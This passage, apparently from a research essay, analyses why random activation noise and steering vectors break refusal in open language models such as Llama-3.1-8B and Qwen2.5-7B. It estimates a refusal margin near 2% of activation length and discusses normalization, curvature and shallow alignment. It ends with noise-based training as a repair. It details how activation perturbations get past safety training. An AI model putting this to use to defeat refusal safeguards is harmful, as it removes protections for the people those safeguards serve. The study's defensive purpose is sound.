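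A flat boundary is a reasonable first guess for requests that a model refuses because they are harmful, and it makes predictions about random noise that we can test.

### The margin that 4.6% implies

The best-measured case is Llama-3.1-8B, where Korznikov and colleagues added random vectors at a relative dose of c = 0.75 and got a compliance rate of 4.6%. Along any fixed direction in the model's 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of relative length c moves the activation by a typical amount of

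c/√d = 0.75/64 ≈ 1.2% of the activation's length.

With a flat boundary, 4.6% of vectors cross it if it lies 1.69 standard deviations away. The implied margin is therefore

m ≈ 1.69 × 1.17% ≈ 2.0% of the activation's length.

The same calculation for Qwen2.5-7B, with a width of 3,584, a dose of 0.5 and a rate of 3.8%, gives 1.5%. A push of that size in the right direction would break refusal while leaving at least 98% of the activation unchanged.

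The 2% margin is a rough average, because margins vary by request. In Llama-3.1-8B the success rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm to 13% for fraud, which implies margins of about 3.6% and 1.3%. Requests with small margins account for most of the successes, so the typical margin is probably somewhat above 2%. These figures also assume that the same vector is added at every token. A vector added at a single token might have to be longer.

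Perhaps the boundary has many faces, and noise succeeds by crossing whichever one it happens to hit. To test how much this matters, suppose the activation is surrounded by n hyperplanes at the same distance, all perpendicular to one another, so that crossing one is independent of crossing the others. Refusal survives only if the noise crosses none of them:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.046,

where q is the chance of crossing any particular face. Solving for q and converting it to a distance gives:

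| Independent flat faces | Implied margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 3.0% |
| 100 | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 4,096 | 5.0% |

A hundred faces only double the margin, and even one face per dimension brings it to 5%. The tail of the normal distribution falls off so fast that a small increase in distance offsets a large increase in the number of faces. The margin is therefore thin even if there are many ways to fail, provided the faces are flat.

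The flat model also predicts how compliance should change with dose, with mixed results. On the single request that Korznikov and colleagues used for dose tests, Llama-3.1-8B complied 18% of the time at c = 2.0, which implies a margin of 2.9%. With that margin, the model predicts 0.7% compliance at c = 0.75. Sparse-autoencoder features produced a close 1% on the same request at that dose, but they aren't random vectors and were applied at a slightly higher layer.

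Qwen2.5-7B fits a flat boundary less well. With a margin of 1.5%, a flat boundary predicts that 28% of random vectors should succeed at c = 1.5, but the first version of the paper reported 10%. Possible reasons for the shortfall are that the judge counts gibberish as safe, the two versions used different layers, and averaging over easy and hard requests flattens the curve. At doses above 1, this is a weak test of the explanation.

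### Whether 2% is plausible

A margin of 2% would be easier to believe if someone had shifted activations along the refusal direction in small steps and recorded how large the shift was, as a percentage of the activation's length, when the model stopped refusing. Most papers report the sizes of their shifts in other units.

Joad and colleagues added refusal directions to Llama-3-8B as vectors of length 2.5. That would be 2% of an activation 125 long, but the real activations are probably much shorter. Gu and colleagues' unscaled noise, which is about 64 long, wrecked the text of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so 2.5 is likely to be well over 4% of the activation length. At this strength, the model refused nearly every benign request. That strength therefore measures how far activations have to move before almost all benign requests cross the boundary into refusal, not how far a harmful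 request is from crossing it the other way.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports how far requests lie along the refusal direction, using the standard deviation among 10,000 benign requests as the unit. Harmful requests that the model answered averaged 2.5 to 3.1 standard deviations above the benign mean, and those it refused averaged 6.3 to 8.3. For 284 requests whose outcome changed between two of the study's test levels, the reading fell by 5.0 standard deviations.

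Standard deviations convert roughly into shares of the activation's length. The variance along one direction, averaged over all directions, is at most the activations' mean squared length divided by the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, one standard deviation along an average direction is therefore at most about 1.6% of the activation's length. The gap between answered and refused requests is 3.2 to 5.8 standard deviations. If the boundary lies about halfway across, refused requests are 1.6 to 2.9 standard deviations from it, which for an average direction is at most about 2.5% to 4.5% of the activation's length.

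The refusal direction may not be typical. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that activations in OLMo-3 vary less along it than along 90% of comparable random directions. That would shrink the estimate further. We should then expect a margin of 2%, at least to within a factor of two. The estimate combines measurements from different models, and it assumes that an activation's value along the direction causes the refusal rather than merely accompanying it.

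The margin may also vary by layer and by training method. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses a suitable measure for this, the distance between mean harmful and mean harmless activations divided by the mean activation length. In Llama-3.1-8B, this ratio peaks between layers 22 and 27 of 32 after two kinds of fine-tuning. After a third kind, which trains the model on written reasoning about whether a request is safe, the ratio rises gradually without a sharp peak. A wider separation in later layers would fit Korznikov and colleagues' finding that noise added there breaks fewer refusals, but the model they tested was trained differently.

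The flat picture fails far from the activation. A straight line can cross a hyperplane only once, so pushing harder in a direction that weakens refusal should never restore it. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested 18 steering strengths on 200 harmful requests and found that some concepts lowered the refusal score at first but raised it again at higher strengths. These rebounds were more common in Llama and Ministral than in Qwen. Gu and colleagues' gradient-based perturbations were as long as the activation itself, about fifty times the implied margin, and still failed on 18% of requests at the most vulnerable layer. Pushing so far that the model produces incoherent text could explain much of both results. Neither result tests the boundary within a few percent of the activation's length, where the 2% figure applies.

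### Why near-zero cosines don't settle it

Korznikov and colleagues measured the cosine between the refusal direction and each of the 30 sparse-autoencoder features that broke refusal on the most requests. The mean was 0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.021. From these near-zero values, they conclude that steering does not break refusal by pushing against the refusal direction, and that the cause must be "more complex interference with nonlinear circuits".

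If the margin is thin, this doesn't follow. A vector 0.75 times as long as the activation moves it by 2% along the normal when the cosine between them is

0.020/0.75 ≈ 0.026.

The cosine of 0.027 is what the flat model requires, even though it looked too small to matter. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so 0.027 is, if anything, high. Near-zero cosines would rule out the refusal direction as the explanation only if breaking refusal took a much larger push.

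The signs of the cosines are stronger evidence than their size. A vector that weakens refusal by this route has to point against the refusal direction. The paper lists individual cosines for seven of the strongest features, ranging from −0.022 to 0.024. Four are positive and three are negative, so at least three of the seven push the wrong way, whichever sign corresponds to refusal. The strongest feature, which broke 35 requests, has a cosine of 0.005. The seven values average almost exactly zero, so the 0.027 is presumably a mean of absolute values.

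That is evidence against a strict version of the flat model, in which the measured refusal direction is the boundary's normal. This evidence is weaker if the measured direction is only a rough estimate. Suppose its cosine with the true normal is between 0.10 and 0.42, the range that Cheng and colleagues found among their refusal vectors. A feature with a cosine of −0.03 with the true normal would then show the wrong sign against the measured direction between 19% and 42% of the time, so three wrong signs out of seven would not be very surprising.

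Korznikov and colleagues also argue that steering disrupts refusal as it forms rather than suppressing a finished signal, because the middle layers are vulnerable. But the direction that worked best for Arditi and colleagues in Llama-3-8B also came from fairly early in the network, at layer 12 of 32, so both accounts predict that steering there would weaken refusal.

Korznikov and colleagues measured these cosines only for features that an autoencoder learned from real activations, not for random vectors. These features could overlap with refusal in ways that random vectors don't.

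### One shared boundary predicts nested successes

The failure of vectors to transfer between requests is much stronger evidence. Suppose the boundary has the same normal u for every request, and requests differ only in how far they lie from the boundary. Then a vector's effect on refusal depends only on how far it moves activations towards compliance. A vector that moves them 3% breaks every request with a margin below 3% and no others. Any vector that breaks a hard request must therefore break all the easier ones too.

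Adding a random vector makes Llama-3.1-8B comply with fraud requests 13% of the time and with requests about economic harm 0.1% of the time. If both categories shared a boundary, a vector that worked on an economic harm request should also work on almost every fraud request of ordinary difficulty. In the data, success in one category rarely raised the chance of success in another. The evidence for this pair is thin, because a rate of 0.1% over ten requests and 1,000 vectors means only about ten successes. But the pattern holds across categories and models, and most categories have far more successes.

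The number of successful vectors is also too high for the flat model. If the boundary has the same normal for every request, about half of all random vectors push activations away from compliance and can't break any requests. In the first version of the experiment, 830 of 1,000 vectors broke at least five requests in Llama3-8B. The flat model allows only about 500, and chance can't explain a gap that large. The high dose of 2.0 may have weakened refusal whichever way the vector pointed, but that would also contradict the flat model. At the lower doses of the second version, Korznikov and colleagues still report that most vectors broke several requests.

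The refusal boundary therefore can't be a single flat surface shared by all requests, but each request could still have its own flat boundary, with its own normal and margin. The 2% estimate would still hold, because the calculation didn't assume that requests share a normal. The transfer results do limit how closely the normals can align. If two requests each break 4.6% of the time and their normals are perpendicular, noise that breaks one still has a 4.6% chance of breaking the other. That chance rises to about 7% if the cosine between the normals is 0.1, and to about 24% if it is 0.5.

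Transfer close to the usual rate therefore suggests that the cosines between the normals are around 0.1 or less. Joad and colleagues found much higher cosines, 0.4 to 0.6, between refusal directions for different kinds of request, including kinds as different as hate speech and missing information. If the normals were these refusal directions, transfer would have been clearly above the usual rate. However, Korznikov and colleagues also found that successful random vectors share a component that weakens refusal more generally. The two findings are compatible if the normals overlap slightly but mostly differ.

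A refusal direction is therefore evidence of what the activations for many requests have in common, since averaging cancels what is particular to each request. A large push along this direction can control refusal on almost any request, but when small random pushes stop a refusal, they mostly do so through the part that averaging cancels.

### How much runs through the refusal direction

Li and colleagues directly measured how much of the lost refusal comes from changes along the refusal direction, but they used steering vectors built from behavioural traits, not random ones. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained 85–91% of the variation in its effect on safety in five of their six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. These figures are for harmful requests combined with a simple jailbreak template, where the effects were clearest.

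They then deleted the refusal component from each steering vector before adding it. If the refusal direction were normal to the boundary, this should have removed the whole effect, but it removed only 11% to 25% of the average change in attack success rate, depending on the model.

A steering vector's component along the measured refusal direction strongly predicts its effect on refusal, yet deleting that component reduces the effect by only 11–25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies more than one dimension, or that later layers rebuild the deleted component. A simpler possibility is that the measured direction is a noisy estimate of the true normal to the refusal boundary. Suppose the two have a cosine of ρ, and a steering vector affects refusal only through its component along the true normal. Its overlap with the measured direction then rises and falls with its effect, which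 produces the strong correlation, but deleting the measured component removes only a share ρ² of the effect. The observed reductions correspond to values of ρ from 0.33 to 0.50, close to the upper end of the cosines between Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors.

The reductions may also understate the causal share. With unmodified harmful requests, the average change was only 1.5 to 4.2 points on a set of 100, and some of that is sampling noise, which deleting a component can't reduce. But sampling noise can't be the main reason for the gap, because the changes were often larger with the jailbreak templates, up to about 21 points, and the reductions there were still mostly between 15% and 25%.

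The equivalent experiment for random noise would delete the refusal component from each random vector and measure the compliance rate again. If the measured direction were the boundary's normal for every request, compliance in Llama-3.1-8B would fall from 4.6% to zero. If ρ = 0.45, the noise along the true normal would shrink by about a tenth, and compliance would fall to about 3%. If random vectors work entirely through directions specific to each request, compliance would hardly change.

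## Normalization, stable regions and curvature

A flat boundary explains the effect of random noise only if refused activations start very close to it, about 2% of their length away in Llama-3.1-8B. Noise might also prevent refusal when activations start farther from the boundary, for instance by masking the signal that normally leads to refusal.

### How much signal normalization removes

Attention and MLP blocks read a normalized copy of the residual stream. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector x by ‖x‖/√d, so every vector comes out with length √d. (A learned scale for each coordinate follows, which doesn't affect the argument.)

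Adding random noise c times as long as the activation makes the activation √(1 + c²) times as long. Normalization divides by this new length, which leaves the original signal at 1/√(1 + c²) of its normal strength. At c = 0.75 that is 80%, a figure calculated from the formula rather than measured.

The loss grows slowly at first and is only 3% at c = 0.25. *Chaos in reason* (2026) derives the limiting case of a tiny perturbation, in which normalization removes the part of the perturbation parallel to the activation and divides the rest by the activation's size. A tiny perpendicular perturbation therefore does not reduce the signal to first order.

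This could break a refusal even if the noise doesn't push the activation towards compliance. Suppose the model refuses when some component of the normalized activation exceeds a threshold, and for a given request that component is normally 20% above it. At c = 0.5 the component is still 7% above the threshold, but at c = 0.75 it is 4% below.

Signal loss would be nearly the same for every noise vector of a given length. At c = 0.75, chance differences in the angle between noise and activation change the shrinkage factor by less than 1%. If signal loss alone made the model comply, nearly all vectors of that length should work on a given request, or nearly none. When Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 vectors of equal length on one request in Llama3.1-8B, 18% succeeded at c = 2.0. Signal loss therefore can't determine which vectors succeed, but it could still bring the activation closer to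 the boundary, so that a smaller push in the right direction is enough.

The loss should also fade in later layers, because the residual stream keeps growing. If the stream triples in length and the noise passes through unchanged, a dose of 0.75 becomes 0.25, and the signal is back to 97%. Later layers can't outgrow a very large dose, however. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that normalization limits what these layers can add, no matter how long the added vector is.

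The available measurements support the mechanism, but none were made on refusal. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) found that amplifying one unusually large coordinate of a token progressively suppressed what the attention and feed-forward blocks added to the residual stream, while erasing it strengthened their output. This matches the predicted effect, but the models were video generators and only one coordinate was changed. Normalization can also weaken an added vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that steering vectors trained at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked worse than those at neighbouring layers, and that inserting the vector just after the next layer's normalization largely closed the gap.

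A direct test would add the noise but make each normalization divide by the length it would have used without noise, which would keep the original signal at full strength. If compliance stayed at 4.6%, signal loss would not be the cause.

### Regions where small perturbations do little

Trained models tolerate a lot of random noise before their output changes. In *Interim research report* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim rotated activations near the bottom of GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping their length fixed. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution did not show this tolerance, so it is specific to activations the model produces.

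After the next normalization, a 40-degree rotation has the same effect as perpendicular noise with c = tan 40° ≈ 0.84. Korznikov and colleagues' revised noise levels are just inside this limit, and their original ones are well outside it. This is consistent with the tiny loss of MMLU accuracy at c = 0.75. But GPT-2 small is an old model with no refusal training, and Heimersheim perturbed only the last token, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

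Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found similar plateaus in OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They moved the last token's activation in a straight line from its value in one text to its value in another. When the texts called for different continuations, the output stayed nearly constant, changed abruptly and then levelled off. When the texts were similar, the output changed at an almost constant rate, at least in the smallest Qwen2 model. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated texts, the abrupt change became sharper with model size and training, and models with random weights hardly showed it. Gemma was an exception.

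If refusal and compliance occupy separate stable regions, the activation for a refused request could lie deep inside the refusal region. Noise would then have little effect until it was large enough to push the activation out of that region, much as in the shell example for image classifiers.

However, a plateau under random noise doesn't prove that the boundary is far away. If a flat boundary were only 2% of the activation's length away, a typical random direction leading towards it in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would still take about 0.8 activation lengths to reach it. A margin this thin would produce about Heimersheim's 40 degrees. With a flat boundary, the threshold varies enormously between directions, and half of them never reach the boundary, whereas a shell has the same threshold in every direction.

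### Why random directions do less than others

Heimersheim also found that moving an activation towards another real activation changes the output sooner than moving it in a random direction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this finding. One explanation relies on superposition, the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere slightly with one another, so a model has to suppress the resulting small errors while still responding to real features. It would suppress random noise in the same way, because the noise resembles those errors.

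Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, identified a flaw in the comparison. The direction from h to another activation x is x − h, so moving along it also subtracts the original activation. When they instead used the difference between two other activations, the effect was smaller, and real activations had hardly more effect than artificial ones with matching statistics. Isotropic noise still had the least effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report saying he is less confident in the result.

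The flaw helps show how signal loss affects the output. If x and the original activation h are equally long and perpendicular, moving one activation length from h towards x leaves 38% of the original signal after normalization, while perpendicular noise of the same length leaves 71%. Moving towards x also changes the output more, as the normalization account predicts.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the error-correction idea in six newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They rotated layer-2 activations towards one direction, towards another, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the effect near the top of the network passed a threshold. They then fitted the angles to a model in which the response depends on

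w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ,

where v₁ and v₂ are the perturbation's components along the two directions, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p = 2, mixtures work as well as pure directions once sensitivity is taken into account. If p is greater than 2, the model responds more strongly to the pure directions.

In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.03 for random directions and 2.42 for the directions of 33 concepts, including refusal. The difference is clear but modest, since at p = 2.42 an even mixture has to be only 6% longer than a pure push. If the formula held for noise spread evenly over 4,096 features, the noise would have to be about twice as long as a push along one feature. This extrapolates a long way from pairs, but it would fit the slightly higher compliance rates that Korznikov and colleagues got from autoencoder features.

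Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus could reflect a more general learned robustness, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards the usual ones, so the result doesn't establish error correction. They measured how far the output moved on short pieces of ordinary text, which is weak evidence about whether a model would keep refusing a harmful request.

Normalization doesn't seem necessary for plateaus. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) reports nearly the same curves in a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without normalization. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus were flattest when the perturbation entered early and had many layers to pass through. On that evidence alone, noise in late layers should break refusals most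 easily, but Korznikov and colleagues found the opposite. Stable regions therefore don't explain the layer pattern without a further assumption, such as that late noise produces gibberish instead of compliance.

### Curvature and sharp directions

Curvature offers a way for noise to weaken refusal whichever way it points. Let L be the negative log-probability that the reply begins with a refusal token. For a small added vector v,

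L(h + v) ≈ L(h) + g·v + ½ vᵀHv,

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Replacing v with −v reverses the middle term but leaves the last one unchanged. Averaged over random directions, the middle term cancels and the last becomes ½c²‖h‖² times the average eigenvalue of H. If that average is positive, noise makes the refusal token less likely on average, and the effect grows with the square of the dose.

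In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated this kind of curvature for steering vectors in three chat models. They built each vector from the difference in mean activations across 20 pairs of examples, then estimated the Hessian of L with respect to the vector, averaged over 12 prompts. They call the 15 eigenvectors with the largest curvature "sharp" and those with the smallest "flat". To test the sharp directions, they kept only the steering vector's component along them and rescaled it.

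| Model | Layers | Largest ÷ smallest curvature, refusal | Inputs on which the sharp vector gave the wrong first-token preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10, 16, 20 | 673, 182, 143 | 99%, 97%, 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10, 16, 20 | 1,990, 647, 462 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 8, 10, 12 | 300, 253, 320 | 69%, 72%, 61% |

The curvature ratios are rough estimates because the smallest eigenvalue depends heavily on how long the estimation runs. When Azizi and colleagues increased the number of iterations from 20 to 80, the ratio for Qwen's refusal at layer 10 rose from 766 to 1,488. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the sixteenth is easier to estimate and much smaller, ranging from 3.7 at one Qwen layer to 12.3 at one Llama layer. Sensitivity clearly varies by direction, but only moderately among the strongest directions.

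The last column is harder to interpret. It counts inputs on which the target token was less likely than an opposing token, apparently without subtracting the model's preference before steering. Vectors built from random directions also scored 60–86% in most conditions across the four behaviours tested. They may have reversed the behaviour that often, but many inputs could have counted as reversed without any vector, so these scores can't be compared with a compliance rate of 4.6%.

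The target token for refusal is "I", which can begin "I can't" but also "I'd be happy to". Results for full replies differ from those for the first token. Steering with the sharp vector made Qwen and Llama refuse 95–97% of harmless requests. With the vector's sign reversed, Llama refused all 100 harmful requests, often repeating a refusal phrase in a loop. Qwen fully complied with 2% of them, the same as without steering, but its partly compliant and mostly incoherent replies rose from 4% to 40%. Sharp directions evidently disrupt the model, but neither sign produced much of the coherent compliance that random noise sometimes produces.

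The best evidence that sharp directions matter comes from removing them from steering vectors. Steering vectors meant to strengthen refusal lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%. Without their sharp component, which carried 1–5% of the squared length, the rate was 88–98%. In Llama, removing the sharp component cut the steering vector's effect on next-token probabilities to between a third and a quarter of its original size. Azizi and colleagues also say that this component accounts for nearly all of the effect, but their comparison doesn't show that because it seems to use a sharp vector rescaled to full length.

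Random noise also reaches the sharp directions. These 15 directions make up 0.37% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so they receive about 6% of a random vector's length. At c = 0.75, the noise therefore moves the activation along them by 4.5% of the activation's length. Whether this weakens refusal depends on the curvature around an ordinary refused activation. Azizi and colleagues measured curvature with a steering vector already added, and it could be much lower without one. When a model is 99% sure of its next token, the main term in their formula for the Hessian is tiny, so the region around a confident refusal may be nearly flat.

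### What each geometry predicts

Three simple geometries imply different results for random vectors. In the table, v is a vector that Korznikov and colleagues' method would add at every token, and "usual rate" is the compliance rate for an ordinary random vector.

| | One flat face shared by all requests | Many flat faces, different for each request | Failure depends only on noise length | Measured |
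|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance as the dose rises | Rises gradually, never above 50% | Stays near zero for longer, then rises faster, and can pass 50% | Jumps from 0 to 100% at each request's own threshold | Intermediate rates on a single request; some models peak and then decline |
| A vector that breaks one request | Breaks every easier request | Breaks another at about the usual rate | Has no advantage over other vectors | Usually breaks another at about the usual rate |
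| v and −v on the same request | Never both succeed | Both succeed occasionally | Both succeed or both fail | No result reported |

Length cannot be the only factor, because all 1,000 vectors had the same length and only 18% of them made the model comply with a single request. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each made the model comply with the same request, then rescaled the result. The averaged vector made the model comply with other requests about four times as often as random vectors did, which would not have happened if only length mattered.

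If the faces are flat and their normals overlap slightly, the gain should be about this size. Averaging cancels most of what the 20 vectors don't share, so after rescaling, the component they share is about √20 ≈ 4.5 times as large. With a usual rate of 4.6% and a cosine of 0.1 between the normals for two requests, the averaged vector should stop the model from refusing the second request about 23% of the time, five times the usual rate. The actual gain varied widely between models, and these runs used doses chosen for high compliance, so this comparison is only rough.

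The 50% ceiling has limited use. Gu and colleagues measured 65% at the worst layer of Llama-3.1-8B with one random seed, but they drew new noise at every step, which gives each reply many chances to cross the boundary.

### Checking the dose curve

A model with a single flat face, fitted to the 18% success rate at c = 2.0, predicts 0.7% at c = 0.75, close to the 1% that autoencoder features achieved on the same request. Korznikov and colleagues say that features generally exceed random vectors by 1 to 4 points, so the success rate for random vectors was probably between zero and 1%. The prediction is consistent with that range, but the test is weak because a model with ten perpendicular faces, fitted to the same 18%, predicts practically no successes at c = 0.75, which also fits.

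The judge's treatment of gibberish makes the fit less certain. Suppose 30% of vectors actually crossed the boundary at c = 2.0, but the judge marked some of them as safe because their replies were incoherent. A single face would then predict a rate of 8% at c = 0.75, which is far too high, while two perpendicular faces would predict 0.9%. Counting successful random vectors at several doses, and reporting incoherent replies separately, would reduce this uncertainty.

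Reversing the vectors would be a more decisive test. Korznikov and colleagues report dose curves and transfer rates, but no test of v against −v. The nearest equivalent is from Azizi and colleagues, who reversed steering vectors that weren't random. At c = 0.75, the 100,000 replies from Llama3.1-8B include about 4,600 successes. Repeating those cases with −v would produce no successes if the stable region had a single flat face, and about 210 if it had many independent faces. If curvature caused most of the original successes, most of the reversed vectors should succeed too.

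## How refusal training leaves the weakness, and what training with noise changes

Most proposed explanations for why refusal training leaves models fragile start from the observation that the training changes the first words of a reply far more than the rest.

### The opening words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the next-token probabilities of aligned models and their unaligned counterparts. The probabilities differed mostly at the first few positions of the reply, a pattern the researchers call "shallow safety alignment". They also raised the probability of refusal phrases at the start of an unaligned model's replies, and this alone made it about as safe as an aligned one. A model that has written "I'm sorry, but I" will usually finish the refusal, even if it was never trained to refuse. By the same logic,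 if an aligned model's reply starts some other way, little in its training makes it return to refusing.

The training loss helps explain this. At each position, the gradient with respect to the token scores is p − e, where p is the vector of the model's probabilities and e has a 1 at the target token and 0 elsewhere. If the model already gives "can't" a 95% probability after "I'm sorry, but I", the gradient there is small, so most of the learning happens in the opening tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow alignment to this kind of gradient concentration and reports that later positions keep many of the unaligned model's preferences. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a related explanation, that models tend to continue as they began, but adds that a refusal can still fail after it has started.

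Refusal may also be concentrated in a small part of the network. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study that traces safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and another that attributes over 90% of the causal effect to 5% of neurons.

Shallow alignment would make random noise more effective. If a whole reply depends on its first few tokens, noise has to change only one of them, and the model then continues fluently from the changed token. Because fresh noise is added at every step, each early token is another chance for this to happen. If a refusal depends on its first four tokens, and noise has a 5% chance of diverting each one, the refusal fails about 19% of the time.

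The opening of the reply probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though. Gu and colleagues found that success rates kept rising as the model generated more tokens under noise, but this may be because their judge needs a few sentences to detect harmful content. A cleaner test would add noise only during the first five tokens of the reply in one run, and only after them in another.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a way to move the decision out of the opening by training the model to write an assessment of the request, then commit to a decision, then reply. After this training, the difference from the unaligned model spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision token. But overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe. A noise vector that flipped the decision might have a similar effect.

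### From repeated openings to a refusal direction

Refusals in training data tend to open with the same few words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition helps produce the refusal direction. At the last layer, the gradient of the first-token loss with respect to the activation is

g = −w_r + Wp,

where w_r is the output vector of the target token r (the vector that the model compares with the activation to score that token), and Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by their probabilities. Training moves the activation against g, and so towards w_r. If every refusal opens with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful requests towards the same vector.

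To measure how concentrated a set of vectors is, Labunets stacks them as the rows of a matrix M and computes its stable rank:

sr(M) = (sum of the squared singular values) ÷ (largest squared singular value).

The stable rank of a matrix is 1 if all its rows are parallel, and N if it has N perpendicular rows of equal length. Unlike the ordinary rank, it is barely affected by directions in which the rows have only small components. For a matrix that marks the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common first token, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if the refusals are split equally among 16 first tokens.

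Labunets studied the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048. For 60 harmful prompts at a time, he took one tiny training step on the first token of a refusal, recorded how the activation moved, and restored the weights. At layer 7, the main axis of these movements had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Training steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant replies or random English words moved them the opposite way. The movements had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60, as did the differences between harmful activations and the mean harmless activation.

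This matches the theory but is indirect evidence about where the direction came from. Labunets took the steps on a finished model, so they show that more refusal training would reinforce the direction, not that earlier training created it. The released checkpoints provide a little evidence that it did, because removing the estimated direction did almost nothing before supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) but suppressed refusals afterwards.

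If repeated openings cause the concentration, varied ones should reduce it. Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings, without changing the model. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings, and was about twice as high at layer 7 as at layer 15. He then chose sets of prompts whose refusals in the dataset had more varied openings, and removing the refusal direction did less damage on those sets. However, the prompts in those sets may themselves be more varied, which confounds the comparison. The model's own refusals also used far fewer openings than the dataset's.

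The fine-tuning test is better because it keeps the prompts fixed. Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, and stopped each run at the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of them. More openings gave a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction then eliminated fewer refusals.

Labunets acknowledges that the study covers one small model, few prompts and only English, and that the derivation applies to supervised fine-tuning, not to training on preferences. He estimated each direction from the same prompts he then attacked, which favours the attacker. He also removed only one direction at a time. Spreading refusal over several directions naturally protects against that, but an attacker who removed several might do better. He says diverse openings alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

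He didn't test random noise, and the stable rank is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose each harmful activation differs from the harmless mean by a shared offset of length a, plus a request-specific part of length b, and the request-specific parts point in many different directions. The stable rank is then about 1 + b²/a². At a stable rank of 2, the request-specific parts are as long as the shared offset, even though the set looks almost one-dimensional. The transfer results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that random noise works mainly through request-specific directions, so varied openings might protect against removing the refusal direction but do little against noise.

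### Training one layer at a time with random noise

The most direct repair is to add noise during training. Gu and colleagues call their version layer-wise adversarial patch training, although the noise in it is random. They collected 4,862 cases, from eight models, in which noise at one layer had turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. They trained on 60% of the cases and kept the rest for testing. For each training case, they added noise at the vulnerable layer and trained the model to produce its original safe reply.

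Training lasted only 20 steps. They then blended the result with the original model,

final weights = λ × trained weights + (1 − λ) × original weights,

using the largest λ, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge) within 5 points of the original. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | λ | Compliance at worst layer | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
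|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 0.2 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.39 → 0.34 | 0.36 → 0.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 0.5 | 0.60 → 0.28 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, base | 0.3 | 0.44 → 0.25 | 0.65 → 0.62 | 0.78 → 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruct | 0.5 | 0.36 → 0.13 | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.2 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.1 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.78 |

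In the instruct version of Qwen, the rate at the worst layer fell by almost two-thirds, but the GSM8K score also fell by 4 points. The worst layer moved from 14 to 19, and the rate at layer 19 is much lower than it had been at layer 14, so the training reduced the weakness as well as moving it.

The instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B improved far less. Its λ of 0.1 means that 90% of the blend is the original model, presumably because a larger share of the trained weights reduced accuracy too much. The accuracy losses in the table are therefore small partly because of the blending, which for Llama also reduced the robustness gained from noise training.

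The test sets are also small. If Gu and colleagues split the cases by request, each model's test set has about 40 requests. Qwen's improvement is then about nine requests, or 2.5 standard errors, and Llama's is two requests, which could easily be chance.

A more serious problem is that Gu and colleagues don't report what happens if a model trains on the same safe replies for the same 20 steps without noise, so we can't tell how much the noise contributed. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) includes a similar control for steering vectors. Plain training on refusals reached the lowest training loss, but left the model substantially more vulnerable to steering than training with steering vectors applied. This makes it more plausible that the noise mattered for Qwen, though steering vectors aren't random.

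### The Qwen result as a change in margin

The flat-boundary formula, m = −σΦ⁻¹(rate), converts Qwen's rates of 0.36 and 0.13 into

m ≈ 0.36σ before training and m ≈ 1.13σ after it.

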